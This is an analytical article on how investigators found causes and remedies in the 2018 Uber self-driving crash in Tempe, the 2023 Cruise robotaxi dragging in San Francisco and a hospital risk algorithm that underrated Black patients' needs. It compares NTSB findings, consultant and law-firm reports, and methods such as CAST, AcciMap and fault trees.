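Immediate braking at 7 m/s² gives v² = 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.5) ≈ 57, so the car would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. But under the jerk limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to that rate, so the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing only the one-second delay would have reduced the speed even less, because the software had already calculated that it could not prevent the collision within its limits and would have gone straight to the alert and the gentle slowdown. To reduce the speed substantially, Uber had to change the delay, the jerk limit and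 the rule against braking to soften a crash. It changed all three after the accident.

The car could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. Police calculated that it could slow at 0.92 g on that road. By the same formula, if it had braked that hard from the start of the delay and the brakes had acted instantly, it would have stopped about two metres short of the pedestrian.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone 34 percent of the time, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet operators used to record events, but its data showed no interaction at that point. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

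### Blaming the pedestrian, then the operator

The first official explanation blamed Herzberg. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) reported these remarks and Moir's warning that it is dangerous to cross at night when lit crosswalks are nearby.

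Moir had based her conclusion on the car's video, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see considerably further than the video showed. Four days after the crash, Moir's own department drove the car towards an officer in similar dark clothing who was holding a bicycle, and the driver could see her from 637 feet away. That driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test does not show when someone driving at 44 mph would have noticed Herzberg, but it does make the description "from the shadows" hard to defend.

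Prosecutors instead charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carries a prison sentence of at least a year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she met the terms of her probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. A criminal case can settle whether a defendant broke the law, but neither the charge nor the sentence changed the software or how Uber supervised its other operators.

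The NTSB's probable-cause statement also begins with Vasquez. It attributes the crash to the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and to monitor the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. This is the best single-cause account of the crash, since it rests on a full investigation and an attentive operator would probably have prevented the collision or reduced its force.

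### What else the NTSB listed

The NTSB then named contributing factors. Three concerned Uber, which had assessed safety risks inadequately, overseen its operators ineffectively, and lacked measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

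Complacency makes the probable cause look less like one person's lapse. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber relied on the operator's attention as its main protection in an emergency, although such attention predictably fades. But complacency is not a full explanation. Watching television at the wheel broke an explicit company rule. Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue earlier that evening, and the NTSB called it a clear example of deliberate distraction.

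The evidence about oversight is stronger because it concerns more people than Vasquez. Each test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

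Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one operator. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that this too was automation complacency, because managers had decided that the second person was unnecessary when everything was going well. Uber had nobody whose only job was to question such decisions. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, was also the safety manager.

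Some of these factors pass the but-for test better than others. Among the factors other than the driver, the evidence is strongest for Volvo's collision-avoidance system, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber also simulated its revised software and reported that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

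The effect of a second operator is harder to judge. Vasquez probably would not have watched a show with a colleague beside her, though both operators could have become complacent. Arizona's role is even less certain. The state required no application from companies testing with a person in the car, but a review would have prevented this crash only if the reviewers had asked for something Uber lacked, such as live monitoring of operators. Uber had also never drug-tested Vasquez, despite its own policy. The NTSB fairly cited this as evidence of a weak safety culture, but testing her would not have saved Herzberg, since the NTSB found that drugs played no part in Vasquez's driving.

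The NTSB made six recommendations, none of them to operators. In two, it asked the federal road safety agency to require safety assessments from companies testing automated cars and to evaluate those assessments. In two more, it asked Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test and to have experts review the applications. It also asked an association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. The NTSB named one probable cause, but its report was not a single-cause postmortem, because most of its remedies addressed the contributing factors.

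### Eight methods on one crash

The British government funded a trial of new ways to investigate road collisions. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity that led the trial, commissioned Neville Stanton to advise on a suitable method, according to his report for the foundation. In a separate paper based on this research, Stanton and colleagues applied all eight methods to the Tempe crash and rated each by how many of six levels it usually covers, from equipment up to government.

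| Method | What the analyst does | Result for Tempe | Levels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Links decisions and events across levels | 39 decisions, actions and events, drawn from a map of 19 actors | 6 |
| STAMP-CAST | Looks for flaws in control and feedback | Failures at every level, mostly of control | 6 |
| EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) | Draws networks of tasks, information and social contacts, then marks the nodes that performed badly | 9 of 16 task nodes, 8 of 26 information nodes and 5 of 19 social nodes | 5 |
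| Fault tree | Works down from the collision to the factors that jointly produced it | A badly placed crossing, disabled automatic braking and late action by the operator | 4 |
| HFACS | Sorts failures into fixed categories | An overloaded operator and a test programme that had not looked for risky behaviour | 4 |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Looks for ordinary variations in performance that combine dangerously | 7 of 13 functions varied from what safe operation needed | 4 |
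| STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting) | Plots each participant's actions along a timeline | The sequence from the garage at 9.14 p.m. to the emergency call | 4 |
| Bow-Tie | Places threats and defences to the left of a hazardous event, and consequences to its right | Six threats whose defences all failed, leading to "failure to detect pedestrian" | 3 |

The methods' findings overlap a great deal. In almost every analysis, Stanton and colleagues recorded that Herzberg crossed in the wrong place, that the operator was not watching the road and that Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking. STEP added the order of events but little explanation. FRAM and EAST showed how widely the problems extended, although a count such as 7 of 13 functions does not show a manager which one to repair first. EAST produced one specific and useful finding, that the car neither monitored the operator's alertness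 nor warned her when she needed to take control.

In their fault tree, Stanton and colleagues traced the operator's late reaction to her phone use, her duty to monitor Uber's display and the absence of a warning. They traced the phone use to eight-hour shifts of repetitive work, being alone in the car and complacency about the automation. These are organisational conditions that Uber's managers could have changed, so an analyst can get beyond "she was watching television" with an old engineering tool and does not need a systems method.

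The structure of the tree is less convincing than its contents. The top of it amounts to

collision = P ∧ B ∧ D,

where ∧ means "and", P is Herzberg's crossing at that point, B is the disabled braking and D is the operator's late action. That is reasonable, since changing any one of the three could well have prevented the death. But Stanton and colleagues used only "and" branches lower down too, on the ground that they were describing an event that had really happened. Read strictly, the tree then implies that Vasquez would not have watched the show on a shorter shift, and that Herzberg would have crossed elsewhere if the no-crossing signs had been lit. The researchers had no evidence for claims that strong, and they describe these factors only as probable reasons.

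The methods differ most clearly in how they treat regulators and standards. In the AcciMap, the lack of national and international standards left Uber without technical guidance on interfaces or test procedures. The STAMP-CAST analysis includes the lack of government rules for testing and Volvo's decision to let Uber disable its safety system. The descriptions of the other six analyses include nothing comparable. The researchers also explain that Uber came to test in Arizona after California revoked its cars' registrations in a dispute over permits and Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state. This helps explain the weak oversight that the NTSB later criticised, because a state competing for a company's investment has a reason to regulate it lightly.

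For their AcciMap, Stanton and colleagues added two levels to the usual six, for national committees and international influences, and made 21 recommendations across all eight. But ten of these repeat three ideas at different levels: rules for vehicle automation, rules for testing it on the road, and permits for such tests. The lower half of the list offers more immediate, practical steps, including two drivers who swap tasks, dual controls and fencing along the central reservation.

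### How AcciMap came first

Stanton and colleagues ranked AcciMap first overall. It tied for first with fault trees on methodological quality and with STAMP-CAST on coverage of levels, and it scored highest on the other two sets of criteria. One of these covered practical matters such as ease of use, training and time. The researchers scored the methods on these practical criteria themselves, based on their expertise and their recent use of all eight methods. Investigators new to the methods might have found different ones easy.

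The remaining set tested each method against seven principles of accident causation that Rasmussen formulated. AcciMap satisfied six, most of the others five, Bow-Tie four and FRAM three. Rasmussen also invented AcciMap, which gave it an advantage, and the researchers concede that its good result is perhaps unsurprising. The choice of levels also favours AcciMap, since those come from Rasmussen too.

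The study's design makes it hard to tell what each method contributed by itself. The same small team carried out all eight analyses on the same facts, so a factor they noticed while drawing one diagram was available for the next. EAST also begins with an AcciMap. A better test would give each method to at least two teams of its own, none of which had seen the other results. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that most of the methods have little or no evidence of reliability (whether different analysts get the same result) or validity (whether they find the real causes), which they call arguably the most important criteria.

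Favouritism does not obviously explain the ranking, though, because Neville Stanton helped to create the version of EAST in the comparison and it did not come first. The ranking is useful as a judgement by experienced users about which method suits road investigators, but it does not measure which method finds the greatest number of true causes.

### What the final report corrected

The comparison appeared in 2019, some months before the NTSB's final report. Stanton and colleagues say they worked from a short preliminary NTSB report and news websites, and some of what they took from those sources turned out to be wrong.

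Stanton and colleagues' most important error was to merge two braking safeguards that failed for different reasons. They wrote that Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's emergency braking because false detections could make the ride erratic, so it did not respond when Uber's software eventually recognised an obstacle and called for it. The NTSB found that Uber and Volvo had regarded the two systems as incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritise one system's command over the other's if both called for braking. False alarms were Uber's reason for the one-second delay in its own software. The mistake appears in nearly all eight analyses.

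It also affected the remedies. One of the 21 recommendations was to leave the car's safety systems intact. This was sound advice, but to follow it Uber would first have had to move its radars to another frequency and agree with Volvo on which system would have priority, as it did after the crash. No recommendation dealt with the lost tracking history, the delay or the rule against braking to soften a crash. The closest was a general call for a comprehensive analysis of human and technical risks.

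The final report also weakened other parts of the analyses. Stanton and colleagues described the road as unlit and recommended better lighting, but the NTSB found that five of the six nearby street lights were working and lit Herzberg's path sufficiently. The researchers treated Uber's display as a competing demand on the operator, but she had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes and it had shown nothing that needed her input. The eight-hour shift also looks less important, because she had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Boredom from repeating the same route remains a possible factor.

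The STAMP-CAST analysis states that the engineering body SAE had no standards for testing automated vehicles on the road. But SAE had issued guidelines in 2015 that covered the training and oversight of operators. They were voluntary and set no performance criteria, so the analysis's broader criticism of weak rules still holds. The remedy changes, though, because Uber could have adopted the existing guidelines without waiting for new ones.

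The same analysis concluded that the failures mainly involved control rather than feedback, but several findings in the final report suggest otherwise. Supervisors had recordings of their operators but seldom watched them. After recognising an emergency, the software waited a second before alerting the operator, who was supposed to handle it. Both are textbook cases of missing or late feedback, which CAST directs analysts to look for. The method was suitable, but the analysts did not have these facts.

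Uber's switch from two operators to one is another important addition. Stanton and colleagues knew that Vasquez was alone and recommended two drivers, but they do not mention that Uber had previously used two. The switch is an example of a test programme becoming less safe over time, the only one of Rasmussen's seven principles that they judged AcciMap unable to represent.

No method could have revealed the one-second delay from news stories. The NTSB learned of it because Uber handed over its data and replayed the sensor record for investigators, and because an Uber executive and a Volvo safety adviser sat in the group that examined the automation. A method can still help an outsider identify what to ask. An analyst using CAST would have treated the software as a controller and asked how it had represented the object ahead, when it determined that braking was needed, and whom it alerted.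 Those questions lead directly to the tracking history and the delay, even if only Uber could answer them.

Uber's engineers could have asked the same questions before the crash, and they already had the answers. An STPA would have led them to consider emergency braking that came too late or not at all. The built-in delay was an obvious example of late braking, and the decision not to use emergency braking just to soften a crash was an example of no braking. Both were deliberate choices that depended on an alert operator for safety, so the engineers would next have asked how Uber knew its operators were alert.

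Some of the researchers' lessons still hold after the corrections and do not appear in the NTSB's findings or recommendations. They suggested blocking the central reservation, where a brick path looked like a place to cross. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash. They also recommended that drivers put their phones in the glovebox before setting off. An operator who ignores a phone ban might also ignore this rule, but a supervisor could easily check compliance. About 15 minutes before the drive began, while the car was still in Uber's garage, the camera facing Vasquez recorded her taking a phone out of her backpack and placing it in the centre console.

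## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing 5th Street in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was about 79 percent owned by General Motors (GM). It ran over her and stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled. Nobody was inside the taxi, so unlike in Tempe, there was no operator to blame.

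### Four accounts of the crash

Cruise first blamed the Nissan. The police found its driver "most at fault", though they also cited the pedestrian, who had crossed against the signal. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It also hired the engineering consultancy Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Cruise (2024) attached both reports to a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides.

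| Account | Question | Answer | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's press statement, 3 October 2023 | Who caused the first collision? | The Nissan's driver | The dragging |
| Recall, November 2023 | Which defect endangers the public, and what will fix it? | After some collisions the software pulls over when it should stay still | How the car behaves before a collision |
| Exponent, December 2023 | What were the technical causes? | The software mistook a frontal collision for a side one | Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology |
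| Quinn Emanuel, January 2024 | What did Cruise tell regulators, and why? | Poor leadership and coordination, and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators | The safety of the cars and Cruise's safety processes |

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the day after California suspended its permits, to examine the company's dealings with officials. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Exponent's engineers studied the car's data frame by frame, but only to explain what the car did. Neither firm examined how Cruise had decided that a car could move by itself after hitting something, or what risks the company had considered. That decision was partly technical and partly managerial, and it fell outside both investigations, which shows how an investigation's scope limits the causes it can find, even when it is thorough.

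Smith (2024) noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reported nothing about GM's internal discussions, although GM was also their client. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the official recall form, lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported".

Quinn Emanuel correctly wrote that the accident would never have happened if not for the Nissan's driver. But Cruise could not control other people's driving, and the Nissan had already stopped when the dragging began.

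### From the green light to the final stop

Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines in the two reports. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he counts the seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

The pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before contact. The Cruise car and the Nissan were accelerating towards her side by side after their light had turned green. She spent 2.6 seconds in the Cruise car's lane, while the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. She did leave the lane in time, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. By 4.8 seconds before contact, the software's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. However, the software considered only whether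 either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car held its speed for about a second and then accelerated gently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when the car was 21.5 feet away and travelling at 18.4 mph. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. But the software was no longer tracking her consistently and did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before contact. By then the car had reached 19.1 mph, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

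In its summary, Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when the car could have braked in time. Cruise went further in the blog post announcing the reports, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent's judgment that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because people typically need two to three seconds to react to a surprise at night. Koopman objects to switching to a human standard, because companies promote self-driving cars for their superior sensors and fast reactions, which makes a slow human a lenient comparison.

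The earlier acceleration may have mattered more than the late braking. Suppose the car had stayed at 13.5 mph, or 6 metres per second, after she left its lane. From the speeds in the reports, it would have been about 6.5 metres further back when she landed, which would have left it roughly 13 metres. The distance it needed to stop is

vt + v²/2a = (6 × 0.7) + 6²/(2 × 7) ≈ 7 metres,

where t allows for the same half-second delay plus 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, and a is a braking rate consistent with Exponent's figures. On these assumptions the car would have stopped about six metres short of her. The weakest assumption is the delay. The software braked because it detected an imminent collision, so with more room it might have waited longer, and Cruise redacted the details that would settle this.

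Koopman argues that speeding up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk was inconsistent with California law. The law requires drivers to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed for the pedestrian's safety, so it is debatable whether the car broke the law, but the calculation doesn't depend on that.

After the impact, the car's left front wheel ran over the pedestrian. The software determined where on the car the collision had occurred from the last tracked position of whatever it had hit. The car's body blocked most of the laser sensors' view of her, leaving only a raised leg visible, and the software wrongly placed her at the side. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved again 0.05 seconds later.

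The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop. The car reached 7.7 mph while dragging the pedestrian, whose legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. One of its wheels slipped against her body, and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault and stopped the car at 8.8 seconds. Otherwise, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

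By Exponent's description, the second movement needed three things together:

movement = S ∧ M ∧ R,

where S is the mistaken side collision, M is the map error and R is Cruise's rule that a car could pull over after such a collision without waiting for a person. Exponent called S the root cause and M a contributing factor, but the but-for test gives no reason to rank them, because the car would have stayed still without either. R does not appear among Exponent's causes at all. Exponent treated the rule as part of the design and asked why the car had applied it in the wrong case.

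### A control structure for the crash

Koopman's papers are not CAST analyses, and there appears to be no published CAST analysis of this crash, so the control structure below is a new reconstruction based on those papers and the two reports. The hazard is a car moving while a person is in its path or underneath it. The main safety constraint is that, after possible contact with a person, the car must stay still until someone has established where that person is.

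| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it received | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Speed, steering, requests for help | Cameras, laser sensors, wheel speeds, map | It placed the pedestrian at the side and the car in the wrong lane |
| Remote assistance, contractors in Arizona | Guidance to cars that request it | A three-second clip, then video and sound from the car | The car moved before they could respond, and they did not alert the crisis team to the dragging |
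| Crisis team | The investigation and briefings to executives | A 14-second clip without the dragging, later the full video | Its members learned of the dragging the next morning |
| Executives | Whether the fleet runs, and what Cruise tells outsiders | Briefings, engineers' analysis, press coverage | They kept the fleet running and did not correct the public account |
| Regulators | Permits and recalls | Cruise's meetings, videos and written reports | In the first meetings, Cruise did not point out the dragging |

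Cruise's reason for the pull-over rule remains unclear. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that the rule may have been a response to months of complaints about robotaxis blocking streets and fire crews. If so, public criticism of one hazard made another worse. This is plausible, but Exponent's public text explains the rule only as a way to get the car away from traffic.

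Remote staff could not have overruled the car in time. They answered its requests but did not steer it or supervise it continuously. The car sent a request after the collision but moved without waiting for an answer. Koopman estimates that the staff were connected within five seconds, while the car was still dragging the pedestrian. In notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator recalled seeing her "flung onto hood" and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw the car already pulling over.

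Koopman infers that the two remote operators knew of the dragging almost at once. The evidence is thin, because someone who hears bumps may not realise that a person is under the car. Quinn Emanuel learned of these operators only after the layoffs. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) also reported that the investigation never established what the remote team saw. Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues that the car had moved before remote staff connected, according to messages reproduced in Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report.

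Whatever the operators understood, Cruise had received session data, photographs and video that could each have revealed the dragging, but it had not set up any of these sources to alert the crisis team. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, looked at data from the remote session at 3.45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, saw that the car had driven forward again and told the team. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, but the pictures were not in Cruise's incident database until 2.23 a.m. The full video was ready at 2.14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified nobody until 6.28 a.m., after it had processed all the car's other data.

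The team's focus on the Nissan was understandable during the night. Early news stories said the robotaxi had hit the woman and did not mention the Nissan, and Cruise had a video that proved them wrong. That focus was harder to defend after 6.45 a.m., when senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided to leave the press statement unchanged. Cruise's staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact.

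### How the dragging went unmentioned

On 3 October Cruise staff met officials from the city, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. They planned to play the full video and wait for questions. In the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, the video froze or went blank, apparently because of Wood's home internet connection. Nobody asked about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise raised it. The video played without problems in an afternoon meeting with the city's police, fire and transport departments, and an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. The regulators would probably have asked the same question if they had seen the video clearly.

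Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The lawyers noted that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that same afternoon, which would make little sense if it were trying to hide it. But they had not interviewed any regulators, and some of Cruise's messages look bad. After the DMV meeting, one employee wrote that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". For the control structure, Cruise's motive matters less than the fact that the DMV, which could stop the fleet, did not receive the full video until 13 October.

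On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, and Vogt called the accident an "edge case". The cars kept running with the same software until the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and Cruise paused the rest of its driverless fleet two days later.

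Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, so a repeat within three weeks was unlikely. But Cruise did not complete that estimate until 26 October, so when Vogt kept the fleet running on 3 October, no one yet knew how often the software might make the same mistake.

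### The remedies that no single account contains

The recall dealt directly with the dragging by updating the collision detection software. Cruise told NHTSA that, with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. If Cruise was right, the update was an effective remedy for a single cause. The other accounts of the accident lead to other changes, some of which depend on combining the accounts.

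| Remedy | Who would act | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise this kind of collision and stay still | Cruise's software team | The recall |
| Correct the map, and anticipate people entering the lane | Cruise's engineers | Exponent's contributing factors |
| Question remote staff at once, and have a safety chief or senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve accident reports | Cruise's executives | Quinn Emanuel's recommendations |
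| After possible contact with a person, wait for a remote operator before moving | Cruise's head of safety, or the DMV through permit conditions | Exponent's timeline and Quinn Emanuel's evidence about remote staff |
| Pause the driverless fleet after a severe injury, and give the DMV the engineers' findings that day | Cruise's chief executive | The recall's defect and Quinn Emanuel's account of the meetings |

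Waiting for an operator would probably have prevented the dragging even if the software had still misread the collision. The operators had a clip of the impact within seconds, so the wait could have been short. The car would have blocked a lane while it waited, but that is a minor problem after a collision with a person. Cruise's recall report does not mention a rule requiring the car to wait. The update corrected one kind of error in classifying collisions, but a car that made a different error could still have driven off without an operator's approval.

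A pause in driverless operations would not have helped this pedestrian, but it could have protected others. Koopman also recommends such a pause, though he discusses the failure to disclose mainly as harm that Cruise did to itself. A control structure makes the danger to the public easier to see because it shows an agency that could stop the cars but lacked the facts it needed to decide. CAST isn't necessary to reach that conclusion, however, since the DMV wrote in its suspension order that the omission put public safety at risk. Koopman also proposed the wait for remote staff without using CAST, so most of the additional remedies come from reading the two reports together.

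Some of Koopman's other proposals are less certain to have helped. He says remote staff should call the emergency services after an injury. There is no sign that Cruise's staff did, but a bystander called within about two minutes. Koopman also thinks Cruise removed safety drivers from its cars too early, and that a safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging. The driver would have had nearly two seconds between the impact and the second movement, enough for many people to press the brake. This depends on the driver paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed.

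### What became of Cruise

Vogt resigned. Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It also created the post of chief safety officer and reportedly agreed to pay the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) on a later recall. By January 2025 it had ceased business operations.

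NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists that closure as one reason for ending the agency's own investigation. NHTSA had opened the case two weeks after the crash to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road. It examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, and noted that the car had taken avoiding action in all five. In the 2 October crash, the car began that action a quarter of a second before impact. The other reason for closing the case was the recall, which changed only what the cars did after a collision.

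## The hospital algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and better coordinated treatment. The programmes are expensive and have few places, so hospitals use software to find candidates. Health systems applied one such product, made by the health services company Optum, to some 100 million people, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*. In October 2019 researchers reported that the software gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients.

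Unlike the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, this failure produced no single event to investigate. A patient with a low score never heard from the programme, and the patient's doctor received no notice that the place had gone to a healthier person.

### A forecast of cost

The software turned a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, into a risk score. It did not use race. At the hospital the researchers studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's primary care doctor to consider enrolment. Even a very high score did not guarantee a place. Only 1.3 percent of the sample were in the programme, less than half the share who scored above the 97th percentile.

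Developers train such software to match a known outcome in past records, called the label. Insurance records do not directly measure medical need, so Optum's developers used each patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label. This was standard practice. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. The choice also made some sense, because sicker people usually have higher medical costs and hospitals run these programmes partly to save money.

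For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had data that outsiders rarely get, namely the scores, the claims behind them and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

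The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A hospital that checked the scores against its bills would have found almost nothing wrong. If R is the score, C the next year's cost and H the number of chronic conditions, the results were roughly

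E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White],

where E means the average among patients of that race with that score. Among the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But when patients had the same number of chronic illnesses, the Black patients cost $1,801 less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work, child care, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. As long as that gap in spending exists, an accurate forecast of cost will underrate Black patients' illness.

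### The label as the cause

Obermeyer and colleagues attributed the bias to the choice of label. To test this, they trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They then examined the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of chronic conditions |
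|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Hospitals would predict total cost somewhat less accurately, but that matters less than it seems because care management programmes mainly prevent emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore do better to predict avoidable cost, which would also select more Black patients than predicting total cost.

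The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

This is the best evidence for any remedy in the case, but it shows only that the scores improved. The study did not follow patients to see whether better scores led to better health. The new label may also miss some illness, because a chronic condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. Patients who rarely see a doctor could still look healthier than they are.

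The label also passes the but-for test, as does unequal spending. If hospitals had spent equally on equally ill patients, cost would have been a much fairer label. No software company can remove the spending gap, but Optum could change the label. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss both causes and concentrate on the label.

### Four controllers

Matt Walsh and David Schulker of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute analysed the case using CAST. They define the loss as death or injury, and the hazard as a system that does not enrol high-risk patients in the programme. An engineer could still take "high-risk" to mean "likely to be expensive", which was the original mistake. A safer constraint would be that equally ill patients must have an equal chance of a place.

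Their control structure has four controllers.

| Controller | Responsibility | Part in the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect substitute for need | They could not see how the model worked and had no feedback on its performance in use |
| Engineers | Build a model that distributes resources effectively | Chose the substitute | They had limited awareness of the medical and social context, no better measure of need and no feedback |
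| Algorithm | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Left some of them out | It predicted future claims, not future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Left some of them out | The model made assignments automatically, and they trusted it and had a similar bias |

The analysis explains more than the label does because it addresses why nobody noticed the problem. Administrators, engineers and doctors all lacked information about how the model performed on real patients. Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. Revealing the disparity would also have required comparing Black and White patients with similar scores, as Obermeyer's team did, because a single average would not have shown it.

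They also find a communication problem. Administrators and doctors did not know how the model assigned scores, while the engineers lacked their knowledge of medicine and patients' lives.

The reasons in the last column are less secure, since Walsh and Schulker cite no interviews or internal documents. One reason, that the engineers had no better measure of need, looks wrong because the manufacturer could count chronic conditions in its own national data. Walsh and Schulker themselves recommend that count as a label. Another reason, "limited awareness", may be too simple. Kroll and colleagues write that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their label concealed it. If so, the engineers needed someone to compare the label with patients' actual health, and telling them to think about bias would have achieved little.

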